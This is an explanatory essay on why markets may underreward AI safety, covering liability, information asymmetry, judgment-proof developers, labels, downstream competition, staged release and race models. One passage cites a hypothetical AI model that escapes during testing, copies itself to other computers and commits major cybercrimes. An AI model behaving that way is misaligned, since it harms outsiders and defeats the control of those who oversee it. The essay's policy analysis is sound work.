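# Why Markets May Fail to Reward Safe AI

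## Why companies spend on safety and where the incentive can fail

A company that sells artificial intelligence must decide how much to spend on safety. It can test a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or an AI agent) for a week before release or for three months, and it can fix the faults it finds or ship with them. When frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make these choices, they affect many people who never bought anything from them. Some economists and AI researchers suspect a market failure, in which self-interested buying and selling leaves society worse off than it could have been. Others reply that most industries sell reasonably safe products, and that AI companies face pressure from customers, courts and governments as other companies do.

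### Buyers, courts and regulators

Companies can lose most of their sales when buyers think their products are unsafe. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples from several industries. In 1982, seven people died after swallowing contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and its market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla lost 90% of its juice sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Buyers also pay more for safety, which has let Volvo charge extra for cars that do well in crash tests. But buyers act on what they believe about safety, which may be wrong. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, though there may never have been a mechanical fault.

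In a textbook example, a $25 guard for a chainsaw saves its owner $100 in expected accident losses. Buyers who know both numbers will pay for the guard, so the manufacturer fits one, but buyers who don't will pick the cheaper saw. This is an information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal, usually the seller, knows more about the product than the other. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, modeled a market in which buyers know how dangerous a product is on average but can't tell one firm's version from another's. Without liability, no firm in this market spends anything on care, because none can charge more for it. Real buyers can learn about risks from newspapers and consumer magazines, but Polinsky and Shavell expect those sources to fail mostly where the harm is small or infrequent, hard to trace to the product, or slow to appear.

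Courts can fill some of that gap by making the seller pay. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes, while under the more common negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. In Shavell's basic model, either rule gets companies to take the right amount of care. But Polinsky and Shavell report that in practice each dollar reaching the victim of a product accident costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. The studies they reviewed of widely sold products, including small aircraft, found no measurable gain in safety from product liability. They argue that buyers and regulators had already given companies most of their incentive to make products safe. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defend product liability in a reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*.

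Regulators can act before anyone gets hurt. In the United States, a new drug generally goes through four phases of clinical trials, overseen by a centre of the Food and Drug Administration that had about 3,000 staff when Polinsky and Shavell wrote. But a regulator may not know how large a risk is. The threat of a lawsuit deters companies less when victims don't sue or when the company couldn't pay in full. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* concludes that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone.

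So far the injured person has been a customer, but companies can also injure strangers. If a pizza van runs over a pedestrian, the pizzeria will probably sell as many pizzas as before, whereas food poisoning would drive customers away. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of Exxon, which took in $22.2 billion in the quarter of 1989 when its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil, and $23.6 billion in the next quarter. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller. When it is a harm, buyers do almost nothing to discourage it. Polinsky and Shavell, who would welcome less product liability, think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

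### The right amount of safety

Economists define the socially optimal level of safety as the level that minimises the cost of precautions plus the remaining expected harm. In Shavell's notation, a company spends *x* on care, and an accident then has probability *p(x)* and does harm *h*, so the optimum is the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h*. Beyond that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm, so a company need not remove every risk. But *h* includes harm to everyone, and a company that maximises its profits counts only the part of *h* that it bears itself.

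A hypothetical example shows how a safety evaluation can be worth its cost to society but not to the developer. Suppose a developer has a model ready to sell, and testing it for dangerous abilities or behaviour would delay release by eight weeks. The delay would cost the developer $20 million a week, or $160 million in total. For simplicity, assume it costs society the same amount. Without the test, the model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The test lowers that chance to 2% because the developer finds and fixes some of the problems. This reduces the expected harm by $300 million, so society is $140 million better off with the test. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lost customers, damages and fines combined, its own expected saving is $60 million. It skips the test because that saving is less than the $160 million cost of the delay.

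| | Cost of delay | Expected harm | Total for society | Total for a developer bearing a fifth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $0 | $500 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| Test first | $160 million | $200 million | $360 million | $200 million |

This developer has done its arithmetic correctly. It would run the test if it expected to bear a little over 53% of the harm (160 divided by 300), so a tougher court or more alert customers could change its decision even if nobody at the company became more ethical. A developer might bear only a fifth of the harm because it is worth only $2 billion, and a company can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it might cause.

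Two of the simplifications matter. The company and society rarely lose the same amount from a delay. If customers go to a rival during those eight weeks, the developer loses the sale but society may lose very little. Real developers also don't know figures like the 5% and the 2%.

### Why AI may be a harder case

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked whether the pressures that work on other companies would be strong enough for AI. They gave five reasons to doubt it.

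Customers mostly can't judge how risky an AI system is, any more than they can inspect aviation software, so they can't factor that risk into what they are willing to pay. Waiting to see which systems fail is poor protection against a failure nobody can reverse.

Companies and regulators also have trouble judging how safe an AI system is, because neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, are hard to interpret and have far too many possible inputs to test them all. An overconfident company will do too little to reduce the risk, and a poorly informed regulator may be too strict as easily as too lax. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that computer scientists still can't give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. This problem differs from information asymmetry because the seller doesn't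 know how safe the system is either. It is worse in one respect, because liability does little to change the behaviour of a company that sincerely underestimates the risk. Suppose the developer in the example wrongly believes that the test would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.2%. It then expects the test to save only $30 million, even if it bears all of the harm, so it still skips the test.

The third reason is harm to outsiders. Biased software for predicting which defendants will reoffend harms the defendants more than the institutions that bought it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so spread out that no single company is likely to pay for them, and the largest harms could exceed what any company or insurer could cover. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,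 as an example of one firm's AI agents imposing costs on other firms, which private investors may leave out of their calculations.

Askell and colleagues also thought that good rules would be hard to write. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, companies could move to another country, and a badly designed rule can discourage innovation or even add to the danger. In 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have since begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements, but that the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years.

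The fifth reason, rapid development, is the most speculative. If AI progressed in a sudden leap, one company might gain such a large lead that customers' reactions no longer mattered to it, and courts might be unable to keep up or to enforce a judgment. Askell and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and added that very fast progress, even without a sudden leap, could have a similar effect.

Competition can make these problems worse, because a company that delays a release may lose its first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from releasing a product before its rivals. Customers may find it a nuisance to switch later, and the early company gets first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. The bigger this advantage, the more a company stands to lose from each week of testing. If one company cuts its testing to get ahead, the others have a reason to cut theirs. The result can be a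 race to the bottom, in which all the companies end up less safe than if they had decided together. Researchers use formal race models to work out when this happens.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that a first-mover advantage in AI might be weak or absent, and presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from how customers reacted and wait for the rules to settle, and some researchers argue that late movers often do better than first movers. Askell and colleagues also assumed that companies care only about profit, but they did so as a kind of worst case, not because they believed it, and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Other motives could matter quite a lot. The developer in the eight-week example would run the test if it counted each dollar of other people's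 losses as about 42 cents of its own, which is a lot to ask of a business under competition but does not require exceptional altruism. Askell and colleagues also noted that drug companies value speed without a comparable collapse in safety, and suggested that older industries already bear more of the cost of their failures.

Much of the diagnosis has since become standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts, lists market failures as one of four categories of obstacle to managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries and problems of institutional design. According to the report, companies have weak incentives for safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and may lose market share if they delay a release to test it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because for the point about delay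 the report cites Askell and colleagues themselves, along with a theoretical analysis of an idealised AI race.

There is also a reasonable case that markets can do much to encourage AI safety. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, observe that large businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they can't measure its risks, and that some AI vendors have promised unlimited compensation to keep their sales up. Customers with these concerns would probably pay more to a seller who can demonstrate safety. Sellers can do so through insurance, independent audits, purchasing standards and investors' own checks. Moreira Tomei and colleagues want governments to encourage all of these, but they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

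### Failures customers notice and failures they don't

Part of this disagreement is about different kinds of failure. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The customers complain, and the agency wants a better chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model of cases like this one. In the model, firms that use the AI lose money on its accidents, so they invest in safety, and competition generally leads them to invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The company supplying the underlying model may still invest too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

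Customers have much less to go on when the risk is a rare catastrophe. The developer in the example avoids disaster 95% of the time if it skips its test and 98% of the time if it runs it, so customers will almost always see a working model either way. They have no record of small failures to learn from, so the careful developer has nothing to show them for its $160 million. Customers will react after a disaster, but by then the harm has happened, and the company may not survive to apply the lesson.

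Trout (2025) makes a similar distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that markets add to the discipline of liability for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own users, but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has some interest in finding a gap for insurers to fill, although the company did not fund the research. The distinction is also consistent with older economics, so it does not depend on Trout's paper.

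The incentive to spend on safety is weakest when a failure is rare and hurts people other than the customer. Rarity alone doesn't remove the incentive, since the Tylenol poisonings were rare and buyers still punished the brand. Some common harms also fall on outsiders, such as the people in sexual images that someone else made with AI and without their consent. Even when a failure is rare and mainly hurts outsiders, developers have some incentive to prevent it, because a large enough disaster would affect them and their customers too.

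### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence shows how strong these pressures are for AI. Economic models can show which assumptions lead to too little safety, but someone still has to check those assumptions. Experiments and surveys measure what users know and what they say they would pay, which may differ from what they actually pay. Sales and share prices after an incident reflect real behaviour, but many other things affect them at the same time. Court and insurance records show who paid, but only for harms that someone noticed and pursued.

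Developers' release records show how long companies tested and what they published, but usually not why. Studies of safety testing help show whether a buyer or regulator who wanted to reward safety could recognise it. Legal texts set out what companies must do, but these requirements are not fully enforced. The longest record comes from older industries such as cars, drugs and aircraft, though it is hard to tell how much AI resembles them.

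## Economic models of hidden risk and harm to outsiders

Economists build a model by making assumptions about what people know and want, then deducing what they will do. These models can show which assumptions lead companies to spend too little on safety. Estimating the size of the shortfall also requires measuring the models' inputs, which hardly anyone has done for AI.

### When buyers can't tell which products are safe

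In 1970 the economist George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explained how good products can disappear from a market even when buyers are willing to pay for them. His main example was used cars, where the owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but the buyer doesn't.

The same thing could happen to AI assistants sold by monthly subscription. Suppose making an assistant safe costs the seller $5 a month per subscriber and is worth $9 to each buyer, a gain of $4. If buyers can't tell safe assistants from unsafe ones, and think half of them are safe, they will pay only $4.50 extra for any assistant. A careful seller then loses 50 cents a month on every subscriber, so some careful sellers leave. Once buyers realise that only 40% of the remaining assistants are safe, they pay only $3.60 extra, and more careful sellers leave. Eventually only unsafe assistants are left, even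 though every buyer would have paid $8 extra for a safe one.

Careful sellers can cover their costs if buyers think more than five in nine assistants (about 56%) are safe. Even then the market is unstable, because an AI company can choose how careful to be, while the owner of a lemon can't do much about it. If buyers think 60% of assistants are safe, they pay $5.40 extra. A careful seller keeps 40 cents of that after covering the cost of safety and a careless one keeps all of it, so careful sellers have a reason to become careless.

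Reputation can partly make up for buyers' inability to see risks. Trout, reviewing the theoretical literature, reports that reputation often brings safety closer to the right level, but works less well when a market has many firms or their products are similar.

### Proof and labels

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a more hopeful answer in separate papers in 1981. If sellers can prove quality cheaply, they will disclose it even if no law requires it. Suppose four sellers each offer an AI assistant, and the safety of these assistants is worth $9, $6, $3 and nothing to buyers. If no seller discloses, buyers pay the average, $4.50, so the seller of the $9 assistant gains by proving how safe it is. The other three assistants are worth $3 on average, so the seller of the $6 assistant discloses too. That leaves an average of $1.50, and the seller of the $3 assistant does the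 same. Buyers can then assume that any seller who hasn't disclosed has the worst product.

This only works if the proof is hard to fake and costs less than it earns. A careful seller who charges $9 for safety makes $4 a month per subscriber, or $48 a year, so an audit costing $2 million a year pays for itself only above about 42,000 subscribers. Buyers also have to believe that a silent seller is hiding something. AI developers often don't know how safe their own models are, so they may be silent because they don't know. A developer might even avoid a test so that it never has a bad result to explain.

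Buyers will usually get something weaker than proof, such as a label for products that pass a test. Suppose half of all assistants are safe and all the safe ones pass. If half of the unsafe ones also pass, two-thirds of the labelled assistants are safe and buyers pay $6 extra for the label, which covers the $5 cost of safety. If 90% of the unsafe ones pass, buyers pay only about $4.74 extra and careful sellers lose money again. Careful sellers break even when 80% of the unsafe ones pass.

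That threshold is surprisingly low, but meeting it only keeps existing careful sellers in business. A careless seller who sometimes gets the label may still earn more than a careful one.

| Unsafe assistants that pass | Labelled assistants that are safe | Extra price for the label | Careful seller's gain after paying $5 | Careless seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $9.00 | $4.00 | $0 |
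| 25% | 80% | $7.20 | $2.20 | $1.80 |
| 50% | 67% | $6.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 90% | 53% | $4.74 | –$0.26 | $4.26 |

With these numbers, care is more profitable only if fewer than about 29% of unsafe assistants pass the test. Retakes make that limit harder to meet, because a careless seller with a 25% chance of passing on each try has a 58% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. The label also needs a tester whom buyers trust. Trout suggests that insurers could do the testing because they have money at stake when they vouch for a product.

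Even a perfect label helps only as much as buyers care about the danger. The $9 in the example is what safety is worth to the person using the assistant. If an unsafe assistant mostly endangers strangers, buyers might pay only $1 extra for a safe one, and no seller will spend $5 on safety if it brings in only $1.

### A company that can't pay for the harm

The usual remedy for harm to strangers is to make the company pay for it. This may not be enough to get the developer in the eight-week example to run the test, even if a court would hold it liable for the full $10 billion of harm. The company can lose at most the $2 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million if it skips the test (5% of $2 billion) and $40 million if it runs it (2%). The test reduces its expected loss by $60 million, which is less than the $160 million cost of the delay, so the company releases now. It would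 have to be worth more than about $5.3 billion for the reduction to exceed that cost.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the general case by modelling accidents caused by people or firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might do. In a later article on remedies, Shavell (2005) points out that such people and firms take too little care and also engage in dangerous activities too often. Suppose the developer's model would earn it $250 million and benefit nobody else. Releasing the model would cost society $360 million even with the test, so the developer shouldn't release it. But the developer expects to pay only $100 million in damages if it skips the test, so it releases the model untested and gains $150 million on average.

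Limited assets can also make care slightly cheaper, since a court can't take money the company has already spent on precautions. Trout credits this point to the economist Randolph Beard and adds that it matters little for rare disasters. In the example, spending $160 million leaves the developer with $1.84 billion to lose, which lowers its expected damages after the test from $40 million to about $37 million.

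Future profits can matter more, because the owners lose those too if the company goes bankrupt. If a court could seize the $2 billion and the owners would also lose $4 billion in future profits, the test would save them $180 million, so they would run it. But a company may be more afraid of running out of money than of a lawsuit. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company in this position takes even less care than we would expect from its limited assets alone.

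A legal duty to buy insurance could restore the incentive. The law would have to require it because a company has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. To cover the full $10 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $500 million without the test and $200 million with it, so testing would save the developer $300 million in premiums. If the model would earn only $250 million, the developer would drop it, which is the right decision when nobody else benefits. This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer ran the test and what difference it made.

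Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in practice. For very rich companies, though, the problem arises only with very large catastrophes.

### Competing firms that use the same AI

Companies do bear the cost of many ordinary AI accidents, and Tsoy modeled how much safety this leads them to provide. In the model, one provider sells access to its AI to several competing downstream firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the AI. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own product, and chooses how much to sell. The provider and the firms anticipate the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one.

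In the model, safety spending buys examples for the AI to learn from. Each sale costs a firm *a + b/N^β*, where *N* is the number of useful safety examples and *b/N^β* is the part of the cost that more training can reduce. Doubling the examples halves that part if *β* is 1, but cuts it by only 29% if *β* is 0.5. The provider's examples suit a firm's work less well than the firm's own (10,000 of them might be worth only 100 of the firm's), but they help every firm.

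Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because part of each firm's gain comes from its rivals. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes customers from other agencies. Those customers are not a gain for the industry as a whole. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 would mean identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm that cuts its costs gains about 3.7 times as much as the industry as a whole gains from that cut. If *β* is 1, each firm ends up with about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

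A level that is too high for the industry isn't necessarily too high for society. Tsoy also compares the firms' choices with the level that would maximise "market welfare", which is industry profit plus the value consumers get from the products. In the five-firm example, the firms still exceed that level, but only by about 9%. Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the best level for society could be higher than what the firms choose.

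Adding competitors doesn't always increase safety. In Tsoy's model, each extra firm reduces the others' sales, and a firm with fewer sales gains less from each dollar it spends on safety. Trout reports the same pattern in the wider literature when safety research is an up-front fixed cost.

The provider has less incentive than the firms to make the AI safe. It suffers no direct loss when a travel agency's chatbot misbehaves, and gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer AI. If it has the same bargaining power as the firms and charges a subscription, it collects half the value of its safety work but pays the whole cost. If it charges by use, it collects only about 35% in the five-firm example. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates its own fee, so the provider never receives that money.

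This doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, though it costs them more. The product is less safe when the firms rely entirely on the provider and the provider does too little. When competition among the firms is strong, the provider can also do more than would maximise the industry's profit, which is why Tsoy says only that it "may" underinvest.

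In this model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces safety. Tsoy contrasts this result with a simpler model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak safety rules can backfire. But if the standard is too strict, firms may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes that the government enforces the standard perfectly.

The favorable result for competition depends on firms bearing the cost of accidents. The *b* in the formula covers only what an accident costs the firm, through lost reputation or fines. If an accident harms outsiders and costs the firm nothing, *b* is zero and firms do no safety training. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. Its accidents grow steadily with use and fall smoothly with training, but a company can't learn about a once-in-a-century disaster from its accident rate.

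### Common accidents and rare disasters

Suppose an AI company could fix either of two faults for $20 million a year. One happens a million times a year and costs a customer $50 each time. The other has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to strangers. Each causes an expected $50 million of harm a year.

Customers notice the common error, complain about it and switch to a rival that has fixed it, so a company that spends $20 million on fixing it may well earn the money back. The company loses no customers over the other fault until the disaster happens, and if it ignores the fault, it has a 95% chance of getting through the next ten years without a disaster. If the company is worth $2 billion, even full liability costs it only $10 million a year on average, half the price of the fix.

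Trout distinguishes accidents by how often they happen and whom they hurt. Common accidents can hurt customers, as when a chatbot gives a user bad advice, or outsiders, as when it reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work. Rare disasters can hurt customers too, as when a company's AI coding agent adds a bug that shuts down systems widely. Trout's example of a rare disaster that hurts outsiders is an AI model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other computers and commits several major cybercrimes. Market pressure is weakest in that last case. People also tend to underinsure against rare disasters, which suggests that managers may give them too little weight even when their own money is at risk.

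It is less clear that competition makes this worse. In the simplest models, a fully liable company takes the right amount of care whether or not it has rivals. According to Trout, competition can reduce care for outsiders when safety research needs a large upfront investment and rivals can copy the results, or when other kinds of research earn more. A safety improvement that every rival soon copies won't win many customers, which is the advantage that motivates the firms in Tsoy's model. The evidence from other industries is thin. Trout cites Farber and Martin, who found that firms invested more in pollution control in industries dominated by a few firms, but also cites later work that contradicts them.

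AI companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster like the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, since it would damage the whole industry's reputation. But each company pays for its own precautions and shares the benefit with its rivals, so this shared interest may not lead companies to spend much on safety.

### Releasing a product whose risks nobody knows

Real developers and regulators don't know the chance of a disaster, and they disagree about it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer whose product has unknown risks. The developer can release the product to everyone, or run a beta test by selling it to a limited group first and using the results to decide what to do next. Users pay less for a product they expect to harm them, but not for one that harms other people. The developer bears a little of the harm to others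 and is more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society.

Suppose each user gets $100 of value from the product and causes $150 of expected harm to other people, of which the developer bears $1. The developer charges $100 and releases to everyone, though society would be better off with a beta test. If the outside harm is so large that even the developer wants to test first, it tests on too many people, because it mostly ignores the harm that the test itself causes to outsiders. If the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the test group's size, a developer that sees twice as much benefit per dollar of cost as society does may choose a group four times as large as would be best for society. A beta test here means a limited release, so this doesn't imply that companies do too much laboratory testing.

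The gap widens if users overlook harm to themselves. If the product does $30 of damage to its user, a well-informed buyer will pay $70 for it and an unaware buyer will pay the full $100. A developer selling to unaware buyers therefore has no financial reason to prevent the damage.

Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. They say that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would do this.

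If the developer and society agreed about the risk, making the developer pay afterwards for all the harm would lead it to the right decision. Suppose, however, that society expects $150 of harm per user and the developer expects only $40. The developer still releases to everyone, because it expects to make $60 on each user after paying damages. The government could charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. To set the tax exactly right, the government would need to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is.

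Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a two-step rule. The regulator first limits how many people can use the product, then looks at the results and either approves the product or withdraws it. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) also considered a developer that can't pay more than its sales revenue. Liability fails in that case because the developer ignores any harm that exceeds its revenue, but the two-step rule still works.

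The two-step rule does so well partly because Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs and assume that the developer is never more pessimistic than the regulator. A regulator who overestimated the risk would hold back a good product under the same rule. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability works well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two don't disagree much.

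### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. In their model, businesses in many sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back. A disaster does more damage if the technology is more capable. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

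Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year. A sector would earn $10 million a year by switching, but if the disaster happened, it would have a 50% chance of getting stuck with the technology, at a cost of $2 billion. The expected loss in the first year is $20 million (20% × 10% × 50% × $2 billion), so the sector should wait. After ten years without a disaster, the 20% has fallen to about 8% and the expected loss to about $8 million, so the sector should switch. But a business that bears only a fifth of the loss expects to lose $4 million in the first year, so it switches immediately.

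Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt such a technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. They also conclude that private firms will adopt it too fast if they bear only part of the damage. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, filling social media with AI disinformation might be very profitable for the platforms but disastrous for democracy.

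In their model, surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption, at least after an initial period. The potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when most of the benefits are far in the future, a short delay loses little of them. This result holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. A separate tax for each sector could lead firms to adopt the technology at the pace that is best for society. If the government can't set separate taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

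The case for waiting depends on how society learns about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that it learns equally fast however few businesses use the technology. If people learn mostly from using it, they learn much less by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning through use can justify faster adoption as long as society can reverse it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether small trials reveal the serious risks and whether businesses could stop using AI after a disaster.

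### When caution costs too much

AI can also benefit people who don't pay for it. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) start from the standard view that inventors keep only part of the value they create, because other people copy their work or build on it. Markets therefore tend to produce too little innovation, and Bryan and Teodoridis worry that strict regulation or liability would make this worse.

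This could happen to the developer in the eight-week example. Suppose its model would earn it $250 million and bring customers and other companies another $600 million in benefits. If the developer tests the model and then releases it, society gains $850 million at a cost of $360 million, a net gain of $490 million. But if the developer has to pay for all the harm and keeps only its own $250 million, it expects to lose $110 million, so it cancels the product.

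Regulators can also misjudge where a technology is going. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the European Union's first proposal for an AI law, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They also describe how American regulators narrowed the development of nuclear power. Engineers in the 1950s were studying dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate, though even at the time people didn't see them as the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Competition sometimes improves safety as a by-product. A company selling a coding assistant may make its AI easier to control because programmers want that.

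Bryan and Teodoridis accept that too little liability is also dangerous, since companies that profit from a breakthrough without paying for the harm will rush to market. They generally prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards to restricting them in advance, and would keep advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. This approach is reasonable for ordinary accidents but weakest for disasters that bankrupt the company or can't be undone. On such disasters, they are closer to the more cautious economists than they first appear. They cite Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for keeping AI out of high-risk sectors at first, and suggest that nobody should use it inside a nuclear plant until it has proved controllable in less dangerous industries.

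Whether stricter liability would do more good than harm depends on how much of AI's benefit and how much of its harm falls on outsiders. None of these economists has measured either amount for a real AI model, and changing the amounts can easily change the answer. If the developer's model brought outsiders $100 million of benefits instead of $600 million, releasing it would do society slightly more harm than good, and the developer would be right to cancel it.

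## Economic models of the race to release first

### A rival in the eight-week example

A developer that is liable for all the harm its model causes may still skip a worthwhile test. In the eight-week example, the test costs $160 million in delay and prevents $300 million of expected harm, so the developer runs it. Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar model. Some customers will sign up with the rival and stay there, so each week of delay costs the developer $50 million instead of $20 million. The eight-week delay now costs $400 million, which is more than the test saves, so the developer skips it.

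The extra $240 million is sales that the rival makes instead of the developer, so society loses little of it unless the rival's model is worse or more dangerous. The test is still worth about $140 million to society. Economists call a gain at a competitor's expense "business stealing", and it distorts the developer's choice even when no outsiders are harmed.

The rival faces the same decision. If the two companies are identical and each gains whatever sales the other loses, the developer's expected costs are as follows.

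| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests first | $360 million | $600 million |
| Developer releases now | $260 million | $500 million |

The developer and its rival are each $100 million better off releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release and expect to lose $500 million each, although they would expect to lose only $360 million each if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that made both companies test would leave both better off, so a company can sincerely want such a rule even if it wouldn't test on its own.

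This depends on how many sales the developer loses during the delay. If the rival took less than $140 million in sales over the eight weeks, or $17.5 million a week, the developer would run the test.

### How many teams, and what they know

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and much of the later work on AI races cites it. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's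 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so its expected gain is *εse/μ*. But with *n* equal teams, it already had a 1-in-*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε/n*. The teams reach an equilibrium, in which none gains by changing its own choice, when the expected gain equals the expected loss. This gives *s = μ/(en)*, up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and have a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams have an 80% chance.

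A higher *μ* makes the race safer because differences in skill matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. When *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

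Knowing about capabilities adds to the danger because it gives some teams a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has neither of these reasons to cut safety.

More teams usually mean more risk, but not always. When *μ* is 4, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Lowering enmity reduces risk more reliably. In a five-team race where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, halving *e* cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. This matters for companies because losing a market to a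 competitor is usually much less bad than a disaster.

The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and never see what the others chose. Real companies can watch each other and react, which changes the conclusion about information.

### Joining a race that has a negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the company down. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

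Beyond a certain number of companies, the race has a negative expected value even for the companies in it, but they still race because staying out would be worse. Suppose winning is worth $40 billion and a catastrophe would cost each company $100 billion, whoever caused it. A rival is going to build AGI regardless, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A company that stays out expects to lose $20 billion. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it faces the same expected loss but gains an average of $16 billion from the prize (50% × 80% × $40 billion). Joining therefore reduces its expected loss to $4 billion, though both companies would prefer that nobody raced.

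Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that critical number. When few companies are racing, extra resources can reduce the risk because the companies spend some of them on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a crowded one.

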